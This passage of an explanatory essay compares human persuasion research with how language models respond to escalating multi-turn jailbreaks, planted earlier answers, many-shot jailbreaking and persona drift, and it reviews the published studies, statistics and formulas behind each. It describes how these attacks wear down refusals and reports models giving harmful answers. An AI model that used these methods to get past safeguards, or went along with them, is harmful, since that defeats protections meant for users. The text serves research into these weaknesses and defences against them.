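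The probes usually classed a larger share of the answer as harmful when the context contained only the last turn. The share tended to fall as the researchers restored earlier turns, and the sharpest drop usually came with the first one, though one of the five conversations did not show that drop. With the full conversation, the answers resembled replies to harmless requests more than replies to harmful ones. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a plain statement of what the attacker wanted, the share rose considerably in every case.

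They also tested the influence of the model's earlier replies by preventing the model from using them when it processed the final answer. In some conversations this made the answer register as more harmful, so the earlier replies had helped make it seem less harmful. In others it made little difference, and the user's messages seem to have been the main influence.

These results fit the explanation that the model fails to recognise a harmful request when it arrives in harmless-looking steps. Some further support comes from a second version of the model, trained to disrupt its own output whenever its internal representations resembled those of harmful content. In its developers' tests, this defence had cut the success of single-message attacks to an average of 3.8%. Automated escalating attacks still succeeded 54.2% of the time, compared with 64.2% on the ordinary version. Such a defence should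 fail when the representations look harmless, and it largely did. But the escalating attacks could also take back failed turns, so part of the gap between 3.8% and 54.2% may again come from extra tries.

The study establishes that a model can represent the same words differently depending on the conversation before them, but not that this difference is why the model complied. The probes measured the final answer, which the model writes only after it has failed to refuse. To explain that failure, researchers would want to know how the model represented the last request before it began its reply.

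The model also complied in all five conversations. If conversations in which it refused showed the same shift up to the last request, the shift could not explain why these five succeeded. The researchers also did not put an unrelated harmless conversation before the same answers, which would show whether any friendly context has this effect. They acknowledge that the probes may have detected some other difference between short training examples and long conversations, rather than the model's representation of harm.

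An experiment that changed the representations would be more convincing. If a researcher shifted them towards the harmful side late in an escalating conversation, and the model began to refuse without also refusing harmless requests, that would be good evidence that it had complied because it failed to recognize the harm. The test would be similar to replacing Claude's internal representation of Texas with that of California to see whether its answer changed.

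If models comply because they don't recognise the harmful request, escalating conversations are less like foot-in-the-door requests than they seem. The householders in Palo Alto knew what they were agreeing to when they were asked to put up a large sign. A closer human case would be someone who attends a workshop without being told which church runs it, and who would leave if he knew. The persuasion experiment is different because its final request was explicit. "Escalation" may therefore cover at least two processes in models, one in which the model doesn't recognise the harmful request and another in which earlier compliance makes a recognisable request more likely to succeed.

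## How the size of a step and a model's own earlier answers shift its views

In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) repeated the induced-compliance experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o instead of students. They had it write essays about Vladimir Putin and then asked for its opinion of him. This experiment measured a stated attitude, whereas experiments with escalating requests measure what a model will do. The model also had no reason to refuse anything.

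In the first of two studies, GPT-4o wrote 50 essays in favour of Putin, 50 against him and 50 about the normal distribution in statistics. The researchers told it that it could choose a side but that one side would be more useful to them. They then told it that the next task was unrelated and asked it to ignore the essay and answer from its broad knowledge of Putin and the world. It rated his leadership, his impact on Russia, his economic record and his vision on seven-point scales.

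The ratings still followed the essays. Putin's combined score, measured in standard deviations, averaged 1.04 after a favourable essay, −1.03 after a hostile one and 0.00 after one on statistics. Lehr and colleagues point out that these effects are far larger than any seen in people. This is partly because psychologists measure effects by dividing the difference between groups by the variation within each group. Fifty answers from a single model vary less than answers from fifty people who already disagree about Putin.

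The second study used 900 essays to test whether choice mattered. The researchers offered the model a choice of essay in half of the conversations, as before, and told it which essay to write in the other half. Without a choice, favourable essays raised the rating by 0.95 standard deviations compared with essays on statistics, and hostile essays lowered it by 0.81. Offering a choice made these shifts about a third larger, at 1.24 and 1.09.

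The researchers checked whether the model wrote more persuasive essays when it had a choice, which could have explained the difference. They had Claude 3.5 rate 600 essays for quality and for how positive they were about Putin, and adjusting for these ratings barely changed the effect of choice.

### Whether the essay or its author matters

Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human self. Cummins and colleagues reject this in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They found that an essay's slant shifted GPT-4o's ratings no matter who had written it. They also point out that seemingly irrelevant details of a prompt can change a model's answers in extreme ways, which can be explained without a self. They attribute these changes to context-window effects, in which the text a model has just processed influences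 what it writes next.

In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues answered that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, not that it is sentient, and presented new data that, they say, invalidate the evidence against them. They had already accepted that context could explain part of the result, since the model's attitude shifted so much even without a choice. In the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025), Lehr says it makes sense that praise for Putin in the context would lead to more praise later, but he thinks this can't explain why choice made a difference.

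The objection is strongest against the part of the shift that occurred without a choice. If an essay by someone else also moves the ratings, that part doesn't require the model to have done anything itself. Cummins and colleagues' finding doesn't address the extra third, because it concerns who wrote the essay, not whether the writer had a choice. The extra third could still come from the wording, since the instructions for the two groups had to differ, and Meincke and colleagues' control conditions showed how much wording and setting can matter.

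Choice could also matter because it makes the essay better evidence of what its author thinks. In an experiment by Jones and Harris (1967), American students read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guessed what the writers really believed. They relied on the essay more when they thought the writer had chosen the side, but still relied on it somewhat when they knew the side had been assigned. GPT-4o's ratings follow the same pattern, with a large shift when it had no choice and a larger one when it did. A model would produce both shifts if it read the transcript as an onlooker would and then answered as the sort of assistant that would write the essay.

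Dissonance theory, which focuses on acts that go against one's own views, fits the results less well. GPT-4o's view of Putin shifted almost as far after it wrote hostile essays as after it wrote favourable ones. Unless it began exactly neutral, one of the two kinds of essay agreed with its existing view.

The comparison with people is also awkward because the large human replication found no effect of choice. For decades, textbooks have described free choice as a condition for attitude change, and GPT-4o presumably learned from many such descriptions. If it is imitating anything here, it may be imitating those descriptions more than people's behavior. Lehr told the Gazette that GPT-4o's result was surprising because dissonance "isn't known to be embedded in language", but the textbook descriptions could explain it.

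### How far a model moves in one step

Social judgement theory predicts that people move towards positions within their latitude of acceptance, the range of views they find acceptable, and resist those far outside it. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tested this on eight models with 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether a young adult or a middle-aged parent of three should get care first when hospital beds are short. Each model rated its preference from 1 (strongly for one option) to 7 (strongly for the other).

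For seven of the models, Wang and Koch recorded the probability of each of the seven numbers. These probabilities aren't available for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they asked it 20 times and counted how often it gave each number. These measurements can show a model becoming less sure of an answer even when that answer is still the most likely.

They then presented the dilemma again, reminded the model of its first answer and added a one- or two-sentence argument for a position on the other side of the scale. If the model had answered 5, for example, the argument might be for 3, two steps away, or 1, four steps away. The table shows how far the model's average answer moved, as a share of that distance.

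| Model | Up to two steps away | Four or more steps away |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 28% |
| Phi-4 | 43% | 20% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 40% | 38% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 24% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 50% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 12% |

Six of the models covered a smaller share of the distance when it was longer, though for Qwen-3.7-Max the drop could be due to chance. Qwen-2.5 covered about the same share at any distance, and DeepSeek-V3.2 covered a larger share when the distance was longer, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

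A model can move further by covering a smaller share of a longer distance. GPT-5.4-mini would move 0.86 points if it covered 43% of a two-step distance and 0.96 points if it covered 24% of a four-step distance, so a more extreme argument would move it at least as far. The same calculation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives 0.92 and 0.48 points, so a more moderate argument would move it further.

The cut-off is sharper when measured by whether a model adopted the exact position the argument favoured. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probability of that position rose by 39 percentage points when it was two steps away, by 11 when it was three, and barely at all beyond that. An argument for a position four steps away still lowered the probability of the model's first answer by 35 points, as the model became less sure of its view and moved to something in between.

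Wang and Koch estimated the distance at which each model's response changes and concluded that newer models accept a wider range of positions. The evidence for this conclusion is weak because they got reliable estimates for only five models, and the estimates for two of the newer ones (4.1 and 4.5 steps) do not clearly differ from GPT-4o's (3.6 steps).

The effect of distance is also hard to separate from how extreme the model's first answer was. A position on the other side of the scale can be just two steps away only if the model started near the middle, and a mild view may be easier to change. When Wang and Koch adjusted for how extreme the first answer was, greater distance still significantly reduced adoption in five of the eight models. Differences in the quality of the arguments, as rated by another model, explained little of the effect. On factual questions, most of the models they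 tested hardly moved at any distance, though they used only 17 such questions.

For most of the models, this behaviour matches the latitude of acceptance reasonably well. But gradual persuasion also requires the range of acceptable positions to move, and these trials can't show whether it does because each contained only one argument, as did the experiments on people. If the range does move, two steps of two could take Claude Sonnet 4.5 to a position it almost never adopts in one step of four. Whether it moves probably depends on how much weight the model gives to the answer it has just written.

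### Planted answers

Wang and Koch tested the weight of an earlier answer by inventing one. They added a line to the dilemma stating that the model, the user or another AI assistant had previously answered, say, 3, when the model actually preferred 5. They counted the invented answer as adopted if the model then gave it a higher probability than the answer it had originally preferred.

In another version, the researchers left any earlier answer out of the line and just told the model to consider that position and evaluate it carefully. Finally, they argued for the model's original preference and recorded how often it kept the planted answer it had adopted.

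| Model | Adopted as its own | Adopted as the user's | Adopted as another AI's | Adopted when told to consider it | Kept after a counter-argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% | 76% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% | 55% | 31% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 100% | 100% | 61% | 90% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 18% | 10% | 97% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 11% | 8% | 85% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 14% | 10% | 53% | 29% |
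| Qwen-3.7-Max | 41% | 13% | 14% | 73% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% | 54% | 47% |

Every model adopted the planted answer more often when it was attributed to the model itself than when it was attributed to another AI. The answer was the same in both cases, so its content alone can't explain the difference. The gap was very large in GPT-4o but only five points in GPT-5.4. Lehr and colleagues tested only GPT-4o, so their results may not carry over to newer models either.

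Wang and Koch describe this as a difference between older and newer models, which they say fits developers' efforts to make models less inclined to agree with users. Their grouping is slightly inconsistent, because Phi-4 counts as older in the experiment on distance and as newer in this one. The models that resisted a planted answer were still easy to sway in other ways. GPT-5.4 adopted a position 85% of the time when told to consider it carefully, more often than GPT-4o did. It seems to have become less responsive to claims about its past without becoming harder to influence in general.

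The planted answer also appeared in the user's message rather than in an assistant turn, so the model had only the user's claim about what it had said. That claim could be implausible, because Wang and Koch used any answer to which the model had given a probability above 0.01%. A model may ignore such a claim because its earlier answers don't influence it, or because it treats the claim as false.

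The researchers varied the wording of the line on 20 of the dilemmas to find out which words mattered. GPT-4o adopted the answer 81% of the time after "Note that your previous answer" and 11% after a neutral mention of an earlier response. The rate was 24% with only "your" and 13% with only "Note that". If GPT-4o adopted the answer simply because it was presented as its own, "your" should have been enough. Perhaps the full phrase acted as a hint about which answer the user wanted. In Qwen-3.7-Max, "your" was enough on its own.

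In Wang and Koch's results, one counter-argument dislodged most of the adopted answers in seven of the eight models, although they call these answers "remarkably durable". The source named for an answer also made little difference. GPT-4o kept about 24% of the planted answers it had adopted, whichever of the three sources the researchers had named. By contrast, a person who felt bound by her own earlier answer should defend it more firmly than a stranger's.

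This comparison is not quite fair, though. GPT-4o adopted another AI's answer only 17% of the time, presumably on dilemmas where it already leaned towards that answer and so would be more likely to keep it. This could hide a real effect of ownership. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment with factual questions, a model held on to its first answer more firmly when it could see that the answer was its own.

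Wang and Koch also placed a model in a discussion with three copies of itself, which argued for assigned positions. When all three copies opposed them, the five more capable models tested lost confidence in their first answer 42% of the time, compared with 7% when one copy took their side. A single ally also helps people resist a majority. But when all three copies supported them, these models lost confidence 15% of the time, more often than when they had one ally. Perhaps some of those copies argued for a more extreme version of the same view and drew the models towards it.

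### Changing one word of an earlier answer

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) put the earlier answer in the assistant's own turn, where a real one would be. He studied 22 openly available models, ranging from very small to about 72 billion weights. Nineteen had gone through post-training, and the other three had learned only to predict text.

Each conversation contained two yes-or-no questions about the same topic, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong told the model to answer as an adult taking an opinion survey. He inserted either "Yes" or "No" as its answer to the first question and measured how likely it was to answer yes to the second. The two versions differed only in that one token, so any difference in the second answer had to come from it. He had 3,600 pairs of questions, from 120 topics with six questions each, counting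 both orders of every pair.

Armstrong measured the second answer in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. At 50% the log-odds are 0, at 60% they are 0.41 and at 40% they are −0.41. Suppose a model says that chess is mainly a hobby 40% of the time after calling it a sport, and 60% of the time after denying that it is one. Subtracting the second log-odds from the first gives −0.81. Armstrong calls this difference the coupling. It is negative here because a yes to the first question makes a yes to the second less likely.

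Log-odds make changes near certainty easier to see. A move from 97.8% to 99% is about as large in log-odds as a move from 40% to 60%. This matters because, in about two-thirds of the pairs tested on the post-trained models, the model was at least 99% sure of its second answer when asked that question alone. In 21 of the models, the first answer shifted the probability of the second by 6 to 22 percentage points on average, and in one very small model it shifted it by 71.

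In 15 of the 19 post-trained models, fewer than half of the couplings were positive. Nearly all should be positive if an earlier yes simply made models agreeable or if they copied their last answer. In the three models without post-training, a yes made another yes more likely in 63–93% of pairs, compared with 44–52% in post-trained versions of the same models.

Some of the negative couplings make sense. For example, a model that has called a tomato a fruit has some reason not to call it a vegetable. The model therefore seems to respond partly to what its earlier answer means, rather than simply continuing to answer yes.

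Armstrong then looked for the cause inside the models. He took the list of numbers that represents the inserted "Yes" and subtracted the list for "No". The result is a direction that describes how the model's internal state changes when the answer changes. When two questions had similar directions, a yes to one tended to raise the probability of a yes to the other. This similarity predicted the couplings fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.43 and 0.85 depending on the model, where 1 is a perfect match.

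Next, he averaged the directions for many questions into one and removed it while the model was running. To do this, he set the model's position along that direction to a fixed average and left everything else alone, like giving every town on a map the same latitude without changing its longitude. He did this for every token, across a range of the model's layers (the successive stages of its computation). At most 17% of the coupling remained in any model, even for topics he had not used to find the direction. Removing a random direction left at least 75%.

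When Armstrong removed a direction from the models' internal representations, the influence of the earlier answer largely disappeared. This is direct evidence about process, which the experiments on persuasion and escalation mostly lack. What the direction represents is less clear. Armstrong calls it a commitment direction but acknowledges that it carries part of the model's general tendency to answer yes or no. In three of the smaller models, even the gentlest version of the procedure reversed between 22% and 40% of answers to questions asked with no earlier answer. In most of the others, it changed fewer than 10%.

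The two conversations differed only in a yes or a no, so removing the model's representation of that difference should remove most of the effect, whatever its cause. The experiment also can't show whether the model treats the first answer as its own, because it had no version in which someone else gave that answer.

When Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 answered as a survey respondent, only 12% of its couplings were positive. When Armstrong told it instead that it was a helpful assistant, 81% were. The questions and inserted answers were the same, so the change of role often reversed the effect of an earlier yes on the next answer, whereas a commitment should pull towards consistency in either role.

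Models also differ in which of their parts use the direction. In the smallest post-trained models, ten attention heads (the components that carry information from one token to another) account for the whole effect. In the largest, the top ten account for only 28–40%. Language models may therefore share no single process that could be compared with the human one.

### Commitment or evidence

The results so far give little reason to think that models show a commitment effect beyond the influence of the information in their earlier answers. GPT-4o's opinion of Putin shifted after it wrote essays without being given a choice, and apparently also after it was shown essays by someone else, so the content in its context is enough to produce much of the shift.

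The strongest evidence for commitment is that the same answer had more influence on a model when it was labelled as the model's own. But the label is also information. A model reading its own transcript is always in the position of a woman who finds a note in her own handwriting saying that she has decided to paint the kitchen blue, and who can't remember writing it. She would probably trust the note more than a neighbour's suggestion, because it tells her what she concluded when she last thought about the matter, but she needn't feel bound by it.

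Treating one's own text as evidence isn't always reasonable. The woman would be suspicious if she read in the note that she had chosen a colour she hates. GPT-4o nearly always adopted the planted answer, even though that was never the answer it preferred. If newer models mostly ignore such claims as implausible, they are treating the evidence more carefully, and a real earlier answer in the assistant turn might still influence them.

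Wang and Koch compared a model's own answer with that of "another AI assistant", which might think quite differently. An experimenter could test for commitment by also attributing the answer to an identical copy of the model that had considered the same dilemma separately. The copy's answer would be just as good a guide to the model's own judgement, but the model would not have given that answer itself. If both answers had the same influence, evidence alone would explain the result. If the model still followed its own answer more often, that would look much more like commitment.

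## Many-shot prompting and inference from examples

In many-shot prompting, someone writes hundreds of questions and answers in which an assistant does what the model would normally refuse to do, adds a new question at the end and sends everything at once. Each answer is a false record of the model's past, like the single answer an experimenter might plant in a conversation.

The method only works on models that can read long prompts. At the start of 2023 a model could read about as much text as a long essay, and a year later some could read several long novels, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested the method on five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, while 256 worked consistently. On yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, around 128 examples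 were enough to make all five models answer as if they had the trait. These models are now old, but the way the effect grew with the number of examples is still informative.

To measure it, Anil and colleagues took the probability that a model gave to an unwanted answer and calculated its negative logarithm, which is 0 when the answer is certain and rises as the answer becomes less likely. After n examples, the average followed this formula, in which C, α and K are constants that they fitted to the data:

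C × n^(−α) + K

This is a power law. When K is zero, multiplying the number of examples by a given amount always divides the result by the same amount. Suppose, with invented values, that C is 8 and α is 0.5. The result is then 4 with four examples, 2 with sixteen, 1 with sixty-four and 0.5 with 256, which correspond to probabilities of about 2%, 14%, 37% and 61%. The probability keeps rising, but each halving of the result requires four times as many examples.

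Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve on six sets of harmless questions, such as trivia and logic puzzles, where more worked examples made the model better at the task. They take this as some evidence that many-shot prompting works through ordinary in-context learning. If they are right, a model that picks up rudeness from examples is doing much the same thing as one that picks up the format of a quiz. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also needed fewer examples to adopt the unwanted behaviour, as one would expect if the method relies on a general ability to learn from context. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) reports the power law in Llama 3.1 8B as well, but also reports that training against such prompts can flatten it.

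### From examples to odds

The main explanation for the effect that the power law describes comes from Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a belief when evidence arrives. On this account, the model assigns probabilities to two possibilities. The first is that the assistant in the text behaves as post-training taught it to, and the second is that it behaves as the examples show. Before the model reads any examples, the first is far more likely. Each example then multiplies the odds of the second by a fixed factor, which is the probability of that example if the second is true, divided by its probability if the first is true.

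If the odds of the unwanted behaviour start at 1 to 400 and each example doubles them, they reach 256 to 400 after eight examples and 512 to 400 after nine, when the behaviour becomes more likely than not. Log-odds turn this multiplication into addition, so each doubling adds about 0.69. The log-odds are 0 when the behaviour is exactly as likely to occur as not.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula for the probability that the model gives to one more example of the same kind. Let ρ₁ be the starting probability of the behaviour in the examples, and P₁ the probability of any one such example if that behaviour is in force. Let ρ₂ and P₂ be the same quantities for the alternative. By Bayes' rule, after n examples the two possibilities have weights in proportion to ρ₁P₁ⁿ and ρ₂P₂ⁿ. The probability of the next example is the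 average of P₁ and P₂ with those weights. Arora and colleagues also multiply n by a constant K, unrelated to the K in the power law, because a long or informative example may count for more than a short one. This gives:

(ρ₁P₁^(Kn+1) + ρ₂P₂^(Kn+1)) ÷ (ρ₁P₁^(Kn) + ρ₂P₂^(Kn))

In this version every example carries the same weight. In Bigelow and colleagues' version, later examples add less than earlier ones:

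log-odds after N examples = b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the starting log-odds, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly further examples lose value. Bigelow and colleagues added this discount, which doesn't follow from Bayes' rule, because earlier experiments had found power laws. The discount is plausible, since the hundredth example of rudeness adds little to the first ninety-nine, but it makes the curve's good fit weaker evidence for the theory.

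### Why a gradual cause can have a sudden effect

The table applies Bigelow and colleagues' formula to invented numbers. The evidence is 0.6 times the square root of the number of examples, and the log-odds start at either −6 or −9.

| Examples | Log-odds from −6 | Probability of the unwanted behaviour | Log-odds from −9 | Probability of the unwanted behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | −9 | 0.01% |
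| 25 | −3 | 5% | −6 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 0 | 50% | −3 | 5% |
| 225 | 3 | 95% | 0 | 50% |
| 400 | 6 | 99.8% | 3 | 95% |

Every row adds exactly 3 to the log-odds, starting from −6. The first step raises the probability by less than five percentage points, the next two by about 45 points each, and the last by less than five again. A probability can't go below 0 or above 100%, so evidence changes it little near either end and a great deal in the middle. Someone who tested this imaginary model with up to 25 examples would conclude that it was nearly immune.

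No single example causes the change. Around the hundredth example, each one raises the probability of misbehaviour by less than a percentage point. The change would be abrupt only if the system always chose the likelier behaviour instead of drawing at random. It would then go from never misbehaving to always misbehaving at the point where the two behaviours are equally likely.

Lowering the starting value from −6 to −9 makes the unwanted behaviour about twenty times rarer when there are no examples, but only raises the number of examples needed to make it as likely as not from 100 to 225. Post-training seems to have roughly this effect. Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with and without assistant training. The trained version started with a lower probability of unsafe behaviour, but with enough examples the estimated probability still rose close to its maximum. Anil and colleagues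 likewise found that standard post-training made the behaviour less likely initially but didn't slow the rate at which Claude models learned it from examples. So a model that looks very safe in short tests can still behave unsafely in a long context.

### How well the account fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested their formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They gave it up to 128 examples of an assistant saying whether it would make certain statements, with answers that all fit one of five personas, such as a narcissist or someone who thinks life has no meaning. The persona's answer was yes for half of the statements and no for the other half, so a model that just repeated the most common answer would have done no better than chance.

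They also used activation steering, which adds a suitable list of numbers to the model's internal representation to push it towards or away from a persona. The theory treats this push as a change in the starting log-odds. If steering moved the start in the table from −6 to −3, for instance, the model should need 25 examples to reach the even point instead of 100. The formula predicted behaviour at steering strengths that the researchers had left out when fitting it, with an average correlation of 0.98 between prediction and result.

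This is better evidence than a well-fitting curve, because it links two very different ways of changing the model. But the formula fits average behaviour better than individual answers, it covers only choices between two possibilities, and the models were small. In at least one other model, steering had no clear effect.

Other formulas fit the learning curves about as well as the Bayesian one. Arora and colleagues compared theirs with three alternatives on seven models of between one billion and 405 billion weights. The typical error, as a share of the average value, was 16.3% for the Bayesian formula, 16.8% for the power law and 16.0% for an S-shaped curve with no theoretical basis. The Bayesian formula predicted a whole curve from its first 5% more accurately than the power law, with an error of 4.9% compared with 6.2%, but this was in small models trained on artificial text. Those models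 had learned from five sources in equal amounts, and the fitted starting probabilities were roughly equal, as they should have been. Arora and colleagues conclude that the behaviour of language models is compatible with Bayesian inference, but don't claim to have proved that the models perform it.

Simple copying could produce much the same curve. Many language models contain induction heads, components that match the current word to an earlier occurrence and make the word that followed it then more likely to come next. Anil and colleagues showed in a simplified mathematical model that two mechanisms based on induction heads would also produce power laws. A model might therefore follow a pattern of examples without estimating what kind of assistant it is writing.

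### Looking for the inference inside the model

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, looked for such an estimate directly. In one experiment they trained a small network on sequences of rolls, each from one of three loaded dice. An ideal observer would become surer which die was in use as it saw more rolls. The researchers calculated this observer's exact probabilities and compared them with the network's internal state, which they could describe as a mixture of three patterns, one for each die. The proportions in the mixture closely followed the ideal probabilities. When the researchers changed these proportions, the network's predictions moved most of the way towards what the new mixture implied.

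They then gave an assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B a list of statements in the voice of one of three personas. That persona's share of the mixture rose from a third with no statements to 95% after 128. The researchers call this result qualitative because nobody can calculate the ideal probabilities for a model trained on much of the internet, and because they did not alter the mixture in this model to see whether its behaviour changed. The measurement also compares the personas only with one another, so it doesn't directly show that the ordinary assistant persona became weaker.

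Dice networks trained on many different dice could also predict rolls from dice that weren't in their training data, using a separate part of their internal representation. Shifting odds between known characters therefore explains only part of what a model can learn from examples. This explanation probably fits insults and refusals, which appear many times in training, better than a completely new task.

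In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish inference from copying, using a task where the two should look different. They arranged sixteen unrelated words on a hidden map, either a grid or a ring, and gave Llama 3.1 8B long sequences in which each word was followed by one of its neighbours on the map. The model could predict the next word by working out the map or by remembering which words had followed which. When the researchers mixed sequences from both maps in equal parts, the model's internal state represented the two maps separately, whereas pure copying should have blended them.

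They also moved part of the model's internal state from a grid sequence into a ring sequence. This made the model more likely to predict neighbours on the grid, including pairs of words that had not occurred in the ring sequence. The result does not rule out copying, because those pairs could have occurred in the grid sequence that supplied the transplanted state. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that inference and copying operate together. That also seems the safest reading for many-shot prompting, though mapping sixteen words is a very different task from deciding whether to refuse a request.

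### Nearer relatives than commitment

Many-shot prompting lacks almost all the conditions that strengthen the foot-in-the-door effect in people. The model has not carried out a first request or had a chance to decline one, and the examples all arrive together, with no time between steps. Many-shot prompting can therefore influence the model without a prior commitment.

Social proof, the tendency to take other people's behaviour as a guide, is a closer match because it doesn't require the person to have done anything. In 1969 Stanley Milgram and colleagues had groups of people on a New York pavement stare up at a window. One person staring made 4% of passers-by stop, and fifteen made 40% stop. In 1981 the psychologist Bibb Latané proposed that social influence grows with the number of people raised to a power below one, the same form Bigelow and colleagues use for evidence. The resemblance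 is suggestive, but it is weak evidence of a deeper similarity because many things have diminishing returns.

The curves also seem to differ at the low end. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments in the 1950s, the pressure on a volunteer was close to full strength when just three or four other people gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. Models may need dozens of examples before their behavior changes noticeably. This difference could just reflect different starting probabilities. If the starting log-odds are 0 instead of −6, the formula used for the table gives 77% after four examples and 95% after 25, with no slow beginning. A fair comparison would need an act that people almost never perform unprompted, and psychologists have good reasons not to show volunteers hundreds of examples of such an act.

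People follow a crowd partly because it may know something and partly because they don't want to stand out. Only the first reason has an obvious counterpart in a list of examples, and even that parallel is loose, because the examples show one assistant repeatedly behaving the same way rather than a crowd.

Repetition alone also affects what people believe. In 1977 Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino found that people rated statements as more likely to be true if they had met them before, and in later experiments each further repetition added less. Again, the person needs to do nothing. But psychologists usually explain the effect by saying that familiar statements are easier to take in, and the effect concerns belief in one repeated statement, whereas the examples in a many-shot prompt usually differ.

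Both resemble many-shot prompting more closely than commitment does, but ordinary learning about other people may be closer still. Someone who reads two hundred letters from a rude man learns what to expect in the next one. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026), a review of how people infer causes, describes several signs that human learning resembles Bayesian inference. In an experiment by Gershman, for example, people seemed to consider several explanations at once and adjust their confidence in each. Researchers have also tried similar equations on people. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), which concerns people working with AI systems, includes a candidate model in which the effect of evidence grows less than proportionally with its amount.

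The reader of the letters doesn't become rude, though, because a person can predict what someone will do without doing it. A language model produces the assistant's behaviour by predicting the assistant's next words, so it learns what this assistant is like and acts like it in the same step. The closest human case may be a ghostwriter who studies the two hundred letters and then has to write the next one.

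### Where the account has to stretch

The odds account explains why one earlier exchange had a large effect in Meincke and colleagues' experiment while five had none on Claude 2.0: the same evidence changes the probability more when the model starts out undecided. In Meincke and colleagues' experiment, average compliance rose from 47% to 83%, an increase of about 1.7 in log-odds. From a starting log-odds of −6, the same increase would raise the probability only from 0.2% to 1.3%, a change few tests would detect. This comparison is rough because the averages combine several models and requests.

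Inference from examples explains less about escalating conversations. A well-behaved assistant would answer the harmless early turns in the same way as a badly behaved one, so those turns should give no evidence of which kind is answering. Evidence builds up only when the assistant grants something that it would normally hesitate over. If the harmless opening has any effect, it must work in another way, perhaps by making the later requests register as less harmful, as Bullwinkel and colleagues' measurements suggest.

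Order causes a similar difficulty. Anil and colleagues put their examples in random order, which fits an account in which evidence simply adds up. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that compliance dropped when they reordered escalating conversations. The account can explain this drop only if the weight of each exchange depends on what came before it. That is a reasonable assumption, but it means that counting examples is no longer enough to predict what the model will do.

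The account does not predict the effect of some contexts. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that success depended more on the length of the context than on the content of the examples, and did not rise steadily with length. Text that reveals nothing about the assistant should leave the odds unchanged, so something besides inference must have contributed. Most of these tests also included an instruction that encouraged misbehaviour, so the length may have weakened refusals that were already under pressure from that instruction.

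Relevant evidence can also have little effect. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), a simulated gambling study, GPT-4.1 played a poor gambler for up to 50 rounds. Its risk ratings hardly changed over the rounds, with a correlation of only 0.032 between round and rating. This doesn't prove that the model ignored its results, since they may have matched what it expected, but its assigned role seems to have influenced the ratings more than what happened in the game.

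Self-attribution is the hardest result to interpret. If a label marking an answer as the model's own matters because it makes the answer better evidence, each example should count for less without the label. Anil and colleagues swapped the user and assistant labels in a set of examples in which the answers insulted the user. The swap changed the initial likelihood of insults (b in the formula) but not how fast that likelihood grew with further examples (γ), and if anything it made the method more effective. However, if the final answer also carried the swapped label, the examples still belonged to the speaker whose line the model was completing, and the test provides little evidence about whether ownership matters.

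## Persona and belief drift in long conversations

A model can drift out of its assistant persona even when nobody has planned an escalation or planted examples. In one test conversation, a user who was afraid to talk to anyone about a traumatic experience confided in Qwen 3 32B, an openly available model. Some turns later, the user said they would never talk to anyone else again, and the model promised to stay with them forever. A person or another model was playing the user, but the drift came from the subject of the conversation, not from an attempt to defeat the model's safeguards.

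To study this drift, Lu and colleagues, who ran that conversation, built a measure of how far a model is from its usual character at each turn. They did this for Qwen and two other open models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

### The Assistant Axis

The researchers started with 275 characters, ranging from editors and jesters to ghosts and hive minds, and wrote five instructions for playing each one. A model answered 240 questions under each instruction, giving 1,200 replies per character, and a second model selected the replies that played the part. For each character, the researchers averaged the first model's internal representations of all the tokens in those replies. This gave them one list of numbers per character, which they could treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

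Lu and colleagues then looked for the direction in which the points differed most. In all three models, it ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to sober professional ones, such as consultants and reviewers. The default assistant was almost at the professional end. They defined the Assistant Axis as the direction from the average of all the played characters to the default assistant. A model's position on the axis is a single number that ignores every other direction, like a record of only how far east a walker has gone.

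When the researchers pushed the models away from the assistant end of the axis, the models more often took on a new identity. When Qwen was told that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally said that a team at Alibaba had developed it, but after the push it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. When the models were pushed towards the assistant end, they gave harmful answers to role-play attacks less often. Pushing two models that had not gone through post-training along the axis made them describe their purpose more like a therapist or consultant would, which suggests that the assistant persona is partly built from helpful human characters in the training text.

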